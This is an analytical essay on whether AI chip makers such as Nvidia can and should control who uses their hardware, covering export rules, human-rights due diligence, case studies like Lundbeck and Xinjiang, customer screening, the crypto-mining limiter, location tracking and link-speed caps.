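The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, was over the line. Its peak 8-bit speed of about 661 trillion calculations a second gives it a score of roughly 5,290. Nvidia could no longer sell it freely in China, so it brought out the RTX 4090 D. Tweakers' *Nvidia komt met langzamere versie van RTX 4090-gpu voor Chinese markt* reports that the new card had 14,592 cores instead of 16,384, and that Nvidia called it 5% slower. Nvidia didn't publish its score, but if the score fell in line with the number of cores,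 it was

5,290 × 14,592 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 4,710

which is just under the limit.

The way Nvidia sold the card mattered as much as the missing cores. The chip is about 609 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 7.7, well over the threshold of 5.92. If Nvidia had put the same chip on a data-centre card, it would have been in the stricter group.

Judging the product is easy and predictable, because an exporter can check a specification sheet without questioning the buyer. It also helps when nobody can tell civilian buyers from military ones. The bureau said in 2023 that China's policy of merging military and civilian industry had made it much harder to identify purely civilian sales.

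But the buyer of a gaming card may not be a gamer. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* describes a later card that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market and meant for gamers and 3D artists. AI developers used it too, because they couldn't get anything better. Beijing reportedly banned the card in May 2026 to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. A threshold also doesn't account for how many chips a customer buys, and ten thousand chips just under the limit can do far more than one chip above it.

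### Looking at the buyer

One part of the US export regulations deals with what buyers do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) lists the sections of this part, which cover military users, military intelligence and supercomputers, among others. For example, under the February 2025 text of the Bureau's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, an exporter needs a licence even for some chips well below the performance thresholds if it knows they are going into a supercomputer in China. The same chip may need no licence if a Chinese carmaker buys it.

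In January 2026 the bureau combined the two methods, using a chip's performance to decide whether to consider a sale and information about the customer to help decide whether to allow it. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), it stopped presuming it would refuse applications to export H200s and similar chips to China, and began to consider them case by case. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. The buyer must also screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

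Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. US rules already required licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, or to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers renting. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. At the speeds given earlier, it equals fewer than 90 Rubins.

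An exporter can't avoid the rule by not asking. It must find out how the data centre checks its customers, and if the data centre won't say, the exporter is presumed to know the worst. (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts this a little more gently, as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping.)

The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre later starts renting to a Chinese company, it needs permission then, and data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers not only the direct customer but also anyone who trains models on a Chinese company's behalf. The rule is interim, and the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

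The European Union's version covers more kinds of goods. Its Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) has a long list of items that need an export licence, and a *catch-all* for items not on it. Under Article 4, the authorities can require a licence for something as ordinary as a pump by telling the exporter that it may be meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that already knows this must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The share of pumps put to harmless use doesn't affect whether Article 4 applies. Article 5 has similar rules for surveillance equipment that may be meant for internal repression or serious human rights abuses.

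None of these rules specifically addresses the catastrophic risk of frontier training. The American ones depend mostly on where a company has its headquarters, so they allow sales to a reckless developer in California but not to a careful one in Shanghai. But the rules show that governments think chip sellers can find out who their customers are, and that governments expect sellers to do so.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

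The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, describe what companies should do about harm even when no law requires it. They aren't binding. John Ruggie, the political scientist who wrote them, distinguished three ways in which a company can be involved in harm, and the UN's human rights office illustrates them with examples like these:

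- A company *causes* harm if its own factory exposes workers to dangerous conditions.
- It *contributes* to harm if it changes an order at the last minute without moving the deadline, so that its supplier breaks labour rules to finish on time.
- Harm is *directly linked* to its products if a supplier, in breach of contract, passes on the embroidery to children who work at home.

A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so and help repair the damage. A company that is only linked to the harm should use whatever influence it has over the people responsible, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

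If a chip company's distributor sells to a developer the company has never heard of, the company is at most linked to any harm the developer causes. A company that keeps supplying a developer it knows is reckless is probably contributing to the harm. Ruggie saw no sharp line between being linked to harm and contributing to it. He thought the distinction depended on how far the company had enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how seriously it had tried to prevent it.

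Ruggie's list doesn't include the share of a product's uses that are benign. When a company has too many business relationships to examine them all, the principles recommend starting where the harm would be most severe, or where delay would make it impossible to repair. If frontier training carries a catastrophic risk, a chip company should therefore examine its frontier customers first.

### Three sellers

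**Nvidia and Intel in Xinjiang.** In November 2020 Paul Mozur and Don Clark reported in the *New York Times* that chips from Intel and Nvidia were running a computing centre in Urumqi, in western China. The authorities used it to analyse surveillance footage and track the region's mostly Muslim minorities. The Chinese company Sugon had built the machines. Both chip companies said they hadn't known about the misuse.

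By then the US government had acted against the customers. In June 2019 it put Sugon on its Entity List, which covers organisations that American exporters may not supply without a licence. That October it added Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau and eighteen of its local branches, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 rule. The listings restricted new sales, but the centre still had the chips it had already bought.

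The companies' ignorance may have been genuine, but it isn't much of an excuse. By 2019 the Urumqi machine was on a public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and newspapers had been reporting on mass detention in Xinjiang for some time. The companies could have asked Sugon what the machine was for.

**Lundbeck and executions.** Lundbeck, a Danish drug company, sold pentobarbital in the United States for severe epilepsy. In December 2010 American prisons began using it in executions because the anaesthetic they had relied on was running short. Lundbeck wrote to prison officials asking them to stop, but they didn't. The company considered withdrawing the drug but decided this would hurt patients.

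On 1 July 2011 Lundbeck announced a different solution. It would stop selling through ordinary wholesalers and send the drug directly to hospitals and treatment centres through one specialist distributor. It would review orders, turn down prisons in states that carried out executions, and make buyers sign a promise not to resell the drug without its permission. When Lundbeck sold the product to another company that December, it required that company to keep the restrictions.

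Executions continued as states used up their stocks, and several states then turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order. But epilepsy patients kept their medicine, and Lundbeck largely stopped supplying executioners. Executions can only have used a tiny fraction of the pentobarbital Lundbeck sold, but the company didn't treat that as a reason to keep supplying them.

**Microsoft and Unit 8200.** On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza, but after the report it hired a law firm to look again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts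 of the report and Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

Smith said the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including how much storage the unit was using, and hadn't read the customer's data. A cloud company could notice a large training run from similar records. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit had moved its recordings elsewhere within days of the August article, before Microsoft cut it off. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military and continued doing business with everyone else.

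Microsoft could disable a service because it owned the machines, but Nvidia and Intel had no such control over chips in a building in Urumqi. Leaving aside whether a maker can build limits into the chip itself, a company that sells hardware outright therefore has to do more of its checking before the sale.

### A thousand customers

A company that checks its customers will misjudge some of them. Suppose a chip company has 1,000 customers, of whom 10 are risky. Its check catches 90% of the risky ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

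| | Risky | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 50 | 59 |
| Cleared | 1 | about 940 | 941 |

About six out of seven customers the check flags are harmless, even though the check sounds accurate. This happens when what you are looking for is rare. If the company refuses everyone it flags, it turns away 50 harmless customers to stop 9 risky ones, and one risky customer still gets through.

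A sensible company would treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. If it puts the 59 flagged customers through a second check that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it will stop 8 of the risky customers and refuse only 2 or 3 harmless ones, but about 2 risky customers will get through instead of 1. In practice the checks won't be fully independent, since a convincing front company may fool both.

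Nvidia already does some of this. According to a report covered in *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026), the company sent field inspectors and phoned customers to check whether their businesses were genuine, then cut its list of authorised customers in Asia.

The size of an order helps even more. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 customers buy too few chips for frontier training, and all 10 risky ones are among the other 100. If the company checks only those 100, it still catches 9 risky customers but wrongly flags only 5% of the 90 harmless ones, or 4 or 5 customers. Buyers could respond by splitting their orders, which is why the new US rule adds up the capacity of data centres that operate as one.

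The largest orders are the easiest to judge. Suppose 5 of the company's 10 biggest customers are training frontier models. The same check would flag 4.5 of them on average and 0.25 of the others, so about 95% of its flags would be right. The company wouldn't even need a statistical check here, because only a few companies buy or rent chips on that scale. The press reports on them, and they negotiate for months over orders that fill whole buildings.

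It is much harder to judge whether a frontier developer is careful enough. The seller could ask how the developer tests its models, what would make it stop a training run, and whether it lets outsiders check. The seller might still get the answer wrong, and the 5% error rate in the example would be optimistic here. But by this stage the seller has found the customer that matters and is asking about the actual danger, and the 990 harmless customers have no bearing on the answer.

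### Unfair refusals

An average error rate can hide which customers the errors harm. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 customers come from one country, and the check relies heavily on customers' addresses. Nearly all of the 50 false alarms could then fall on those 100, and nearly half of them would lose their supplier, while customers elsewhere would barely be affected.

The US rules openly sort companies this way. Since November, advanced chips have needed a licence to go to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but the National Law Review notes an exception for buyers headquartered in the US, as long as suppliers file monthly reports. A Malaysian hospital group therefore has to wait for a licence that an American company in Malaysia doesn't need.

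A government may have some reason to judge customers by nationality, since a state can force its own companies to help its army. But a seller worried about catastrophic training has little reason to do so, because a dangerous training run is no safer when an American company does it. Asking every customer above a certain size the same questions would be fairer and more useful.

Product-level rules can be unfair too, and to everyone in a country at once. A gamer in Chengdu who wanted an RTX 4090 got a slower card at the 4090's original price, though nobody suspected him of anything and he had no chance to explain himself.

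### Companies as judges

Nobody elected Nvidia to decide who may train an AI model, and a customer it turns down can't appeal to a court. In 2023 an industry commenter made nearly the opposite argument, telling the Bureau of Industry and Security that exporters' compliance programmes were already so sophisticated that more controls were unnecessary. The bureau replied that these programmes only implement the rules as written and can't replace them.

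A company can refuse a sale without finding the customer guilty of anything, though. Lundbeck didn't need a judge's permission to stop supplying prisons, and no customer has a right to fifty thousand accelerators. A company that ships the chips to avoid judging the customer has still made a decision that other people must live with.

The objection is stronger when the seller dominates the market, because being refused by Nvidia can come close to being banned. Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic and supports OpenAI's leases, so it might be tempted to find safety problems at their rivals. It should therefore publish its criteria, give reasons for its refusals and let somebody independent hear complaints. A government standard for the largest orders would be better still. Until there is one, Nvidia has to use its own judgement, as it does when deciding whether a customer can pay.

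The November rule makes companies investigate a good deal in any case. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

### Resale and rental

Chips are easier to trace than knowledge, but a customer can still pass them on. Lundbeck's signed promise is one precaution, and a seller can back it up with inspections and by refusing to deal again with anyone who breaks it. Some goods will leak anyway. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. That shows both that smuggling continues and that refusing sales makes it expensive. (Whether a refusal does enough good when somebody else will supply the buyer is the question about rivals again.)

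Renting is harder to deal with, but a chip maker can supply a cloud company on conditions about how it behaves. Downing reports that Nvidia has given its cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese business. This sales policy sets a required share of benign business, and it works badly.

Suppose the quota applies to computing capacity. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could then rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, which is about 65 times the threshold in the US rule. A data centre with 1,400 could rent out 686 and stay below that threshold. Both have the same share of approved customers, but only the large one provides enough computing to matter. A giant data centre with a million H100s would still be over the threshold if it rented just 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, although 99.9% of its capacity went to others. (A separate US rule does apply when Chinese companies use more than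 half of a data centre.)

A company worried about frontier training by anyone would have the same problem as the rifle dealer, whose extra sales to peaceful armies did nothing about the militia.

### What the benign share says about a known buyer

In the example of the thousand customers, 99% are harmless. If the company knows nothing about a buyer, it can reasonably put the chance that he is risky at 1%. If the check flags him, the chance rises to 15%. If he then says he wants the chips to train a frontier model, and that is what the company means by risky, the chance is close to 100%. None of this changes the share of the company's customers who are harmless, which is still 99%.

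The share of a product's uses that are benign lets a supplier make a reasonable guess about an unknown buyer, but it adds very little when the supplier knows who is buying and why. Lundbeck had an excellent reason to keep making pentobarbital because epilepsy patients used it, but their use gave the company no reason to send the drug to a prison.

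## Nvidia's mining limiter and other restrictions built into products

Chip makers can sometimes design a product to work well for one use and poorly for another. In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards that ran games at full speed but slowed down when their owners used them to mine a cryptocurrency. Lundbeck could choose who received its pentobarbital, but it couldn't make a version that treated epilepsy and couldn't be used in executions.

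### Halving the speed of mining

Until September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by *mining*, which meant using a computer to help verify transactions by making enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle. GPUs are good at this because the guesses don't depend on one another. When Ethereum's price soared in the winter of 2020–21, miners bought so many gaming cards that Nvidia and AMD couldn't meet demand.

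Nvidia announced its response on 18 February 2021 in a blog post, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). The RTX 3060, a gaming card due a week later, would come with drivers (the software through which a computer operates the card) that detected signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about 50%. Miners could instead buy a separate line of cards called Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMPs), which couldn't draw graphics. CMPs had no display sockets, which improved airflow and let miners pack them more tightly. Wuebbling added that their chips had fallen short of the standard for gaming cards, so selling them to miners didn't reduce the supply of cards for gamers.

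A 50% cut in mining speed makes mining less profitable but not impossible. An RTX 3060 at full speed could earn a miner about $5 a day in profit that March, enough to cover its $329 list price in 66 days. At half speed, the profit would be at most $2.50 a day, and less if the electricity bill didn't also fall by half. The miner would need at least 130 days to recover the price of the card, and Ethereum's price could fall in the meantime.

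### A driver released by mistake

The limiter depended on the driver, and the card accepted only drivers that carried Nvidia's digital signature. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally gave developers and Windows testers a signed driver without the complete limiter. Nvidia withdrew it but couldn't recall the copies that many people had already downloaded, and the driver had no expiry date. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, concluded that miners on Windows could probably use it indefinitely. The damage was partial, because some of the other checks still worked and large mining operations preferred Linux, which the driver didn't support.

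Nvidia put the limit back in a later driver, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, and began shipping revised cards in mid-May. On 18 May it extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. According to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, the new cards would not run with drivers older than a certain version, so their owners couldn't avoid the limit by going back to a driver that lacked it.

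Retailers labelled these cards "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the limit didn't apply to cards people had already bought. By early 2022, nearly all the desktop gaming cards of that generation that Nvidia shipped had the limit. Nvidia's revenue from its separate mining cards was $550 million in fiscal 2022, about 2% of its $26.9 billion total, according to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*. Sales of the mining cards fell from $105 million in the autumn quarter to $24 million in the winter quarter.

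Miners gradually found ways round the limiter. On 7 May 2022, almost a year after the Lite Hash Rate cards went on sale, the mining software company NiceHash said it could remove the limit completely on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022).

The problem disappeared on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a way of verifying transactions that needs no mining. Nvidia dropped the limiter in a new driver about a month later, reportedly without mentioning the change in the release notes. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) covered the driver on 13 October. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes a test on a similar currency in which the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's speed from 75 million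 to 103 million guesses a second.

### What Nvidia knew about its miners

The day before NiceHash's announcement, Nvidia settled a case about an earlier mining boom. During 2017 the price of Ethereum's currency rose from under $10 to nearly $800. Nvidia's managers wanted to sell to miners while protecting the supply of cards for gamers, so they launched an earlier line of mining cards, also called CMPs, but miners kept buying gaming cards too.

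The US securities regulator, the SEC (2022), found that for two quarters Nvidia failed to tell investors that mining was a significant reason for the growth in its gaming revenue, which rose 52% and then 25% year on year. In a settlement announced on 6 May 2022, Nvidia agreed to pay $5.5 million, about five hours of its revenue in the year that included those quarters, without admitting or denying the findings.

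The case was about what Nvidia owed its shareholders, but one finding bears on the plea of ignorance. Nvidia couldn't tell which gaming cards miners had bought, or when. Its sales staff, particularly in China, nonetheless reported that miners were driving much of the demand, and other employees made estimates that pointed the same way. So a seller can be unable to trace a single misused card and still know that a lot of its cards are going to one use. (In early 2022 Nvidia was still telling investors that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand.)

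### Why mining was easy to recognise

Nvidia picked out one use of a general-purpose chip, made that use less attractive and went on serving gamers. Wuebbling begins the posts by saying that the chips are programmable and that people keep finding new uses for them, such as weather simulation and gene sequencing. Smith tested the RTX 3060 and never saw the limiter slow down anything except Ethereum mining.

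No law required Nvidia to limit mining, which was a legal use of its graphics cards. Nvidia had commercial reasons for discouraging it. Smith points out that mining cards sold for higher prices, and that keeping gaming cards away from miners would prevent a flood of second-hand ones when the boom ended, as had happened in 2018. Gamers benefited too, and Nvidia may well have cared about them, but a company that restricts lawful customers to protect its market can't easily claim that restricting customers for safety would be improper.

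However, Ethereum mining was unusually easy to detect. A card that is mining spends nearly all its time fetching data from random places in its memory, and Smith notes that this looks quite unlike a game or most other computing. Frontier training has no such distinctive pattern, because a chip in a cluster of a hundred thousand does the same kinds of calculation as a chip in a hospital server training a small network to read scans.

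A driver might be able to distinguish training from inference, because only training calculates changes to the weights. But a limit on all training would also slow down the hospital, and it would miss the large part of reinforcement learning that consists of inference. Frontier training stands out by the number of chips it uses and how closely they work together, and a single chip's calculations reveal little about either. So the limiter shows that a supplier can sometimes separate a chip's uses, but Nvidia couldn't adapt it to frontier training just by changing the pattern it detects.

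### Keeping gaming cards out of data centres

Nvidia had already tried to separate its customers by contract. In late 2017 it changed the licence for its GeForce drivers to rule out "datacenter deployment". Buyers owned their gaming cards, but the cards were of little use without the driver, so the driver's licence could restrict how buyers used them.

In 2017, Nvidia added a licence term that restricted the use of its gaming cards in data centres, including for AI, but made an exception for blockchain processing, which includes mining. Nvidia said that it hadn't designed the cards to run around the clock in a data centre, and that it didn't want to stop researchers from using a few of them on a small scale. The term also protected sales of its data-centre accelerators, which cost far more. A little over three years later, Nvidia was slowing down mining on its gaming cards, and in both cases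 it restricted the use that was inconvenient for its business at the time.

A licence term needs no detection software, but it doesn't physically stop anybody. Nvidia has to discover the breach and then complain, withhold support or sue, which works poorly against an anonymous buyer with a rack of cards in a warehouse. The 2017 licence also didn't define a data centre, which made it harder to tell who was breaking it.

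A licence term would work better against a frontier developer, which has a known address, a reputation and a constant need for new chips. Nvidia could forbid developers to use its accelerators for training above a certain size unless they had met some safety standard. A developer could break the term, but a training run on a hundred thousand chips involves hundreds of people and is hard to hide from the company that supplies and services the hardware.

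### Checking where a chip is

A supplier can also build in a way to find out whether a chip has gone astray. One method is to time a reply. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

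away. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but can't make it seem much nearer. Timing from several servers narrows down the location, provided that nobody has copied the key.

Nvidia introduced its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small open-source program on its servers, and the program sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. On Blackwell and Rubin chips, Nvidia can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The tool doesn't offer this check for Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200.

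On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than half as many as xAI put in Colossus 1. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it hasn't given a start date or, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

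The precision of the location checks is uncertain. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that they would be accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not two data centres in the same town.

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require chip makers to track their advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspect the chips have reached prohibited users (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach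 it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that an industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia announced its new requirement three days before its chief executive, Huang, faced questions at a Senate hearing. The tool may not work as well as Nvidia hopes, and the group may have had a more demanding kind of tracking in mind. Still, it is worth asking whether companies that call something infeasible have tried it.

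Location checks address smuggling, but they don't reveal who is using a chip, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. Someone can use a chip for a dangerous training run even when it is where it should be.

### Limiting the links

Restricting the links between chips targets the activity of concern more directly. Sastry and colleagues discuss physically limiting chip-to-chip networking to cap how much computing anyone can assemble for one model. A maker could let chips communicate quickly within a group of, say, 256, but only slowly with chips outside it.

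Suppose each group trains its own copy of a model with a trillion weights. After every step, the groups have to share their proposed changes, which come to about 2 terabytes at two bytes for each weight. With a modern data-centre network that gives each chip 50 gigabytes a second, a group can send this in

2,000 ÷ (256 × 50) ≈ 0.16 seconds.

If the maker capped the whole group of chips at 1 gigabyte a second, transferring 2,000 gigabytes would take 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. If the calculations for one step took ten seconds, the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time.

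Most other customers would hardly notice this restriction. A hospital with eight chips never needs a second group. A company that runs finished models for the public mainly sends out text, and a thousand-word answer is about 6,000 bytes, so the same slow connection could carry over 160,000 answers a second. Of the restrictions here, this one best separates frontier training from benign AI work.

The cap would separate benign uses from worrying ones imperfectly. Climate modellers may use about a thousand chips together, so they would need an exemption or a bigger group. The cap would hinder reinforcement learning less, since each group can generate its own attempts at a problem without exchanging data with the others. Researchers are also learning to train models with less communication, and the maker would have to lower the cap with each improvement.

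The limit would also have to be severe. In 2022 Nvidia reduced the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second to make the A800, which it could then export to China. It later sold the H800, a similarly slowed version of the H100. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower links evidently hindered such training without preventing it.

As of the end of 2026, severe link limits remain a proposal. The Chip Security Act is mainly about where chips are, though it would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards against misuse.

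### Cost, security and owners' control

Some of these restrictions cost little. Nvidia gives Fleet Intelligence away, and the mining cards brought in money. A limit on links would cost more, because Nvidia would have to design and stock another version of each product, and some customers would pay less for it or buy from a rival. But Nvidia has made special versions before, for miners and for China, when it thought the sales justified the extra work.

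One security worry is that people will break the restriction, as miners did. Nvidia's limiter still had some value, because it held up fairly well on many cards for most of a year and mining profits depend on timing. Anyone could try to break it as a hobby, at home with one card, whereas a frontier developer would have to defeat the restriction on tens of thousands of chips, keep its staff quiet and go on asking the manufacturer for repairs. But if frontier training carries a catastrophic risk, a single failure might be enough for disaster, so a seller shouldn't treat a restriction as a substitute for knowing its customer.

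The other worry is that the restriction will give attackers a way in. China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about its verification features, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling*. Nvidia replied to such concerns that customers install the tracking software themselves and that it contains no hidden access. The danger depends a good deal on the design. Hijacking a program that only reads and reports data could reveal where the chips are, a limited harm, but hijacking a remote off switch could shut down a hospital. It is unclear whether Nvidia can disable chips remotely. A fixed limit on links avoids this problem because it works without remote access to the chip.

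Errors in either kind of system can harm legitimate users. A slow network, for instance, might cause a location check to wrongly suggest that a university in Malaysia has shipped its chips to China. If the supplier sends someone to look, the university loses an afternoon, but if the supplier cuts off support automatically, it might lose months of work. Suppliers could also exempt small installations.

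People object most strongly to owners losing control, and with good reason, because somebody who has paid for a computer expects to decide what it does. Nvidia handled this reasonably well in May 2021, when it put the limit only on new cards and had sellers label them, so buyers knew about it and could refuse. A limit added after the sale would be much harder to defend. Buyers also have less choice when one supplier dominates the market, which is a reason to let outsiders inspect the software and to have lawmakers decide which uses to restrict. Even so, ownership has limits. For example, owning a lorry doesn't give anyone the right to drive it without a tachograph.

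### What is left of "we can't control what buyers do"

A supplier can restrict one use of a general-purpose chip without spoiling the others, as Nvidia did when it limited cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards for the benefit of gamers. Suppliers therefore can't excuse themselves by saying that such a restriction is impossible. Nvidia is also losing the excuse that it doesn't know where its accelerators are after they ship, because it is extending its tracking tool to more customers.

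A seller has a stronger argument if it means that a chip can't detect frontier training by itself. The argument is fair for a few dozen accelerators sold to a stranger. It matters much less when a known frontier developer orders fifty thousand, because the seller can infer their purpose from the buyer and the size of the order.

A seller who foresees a harm should take reasonable steps to reduce it, and a step can be reasonable even if a determined buyer could eventually get round it. Nvidia evidently thought so in 2021, when it had its engineers build a limiter that only halved the speed of mining.
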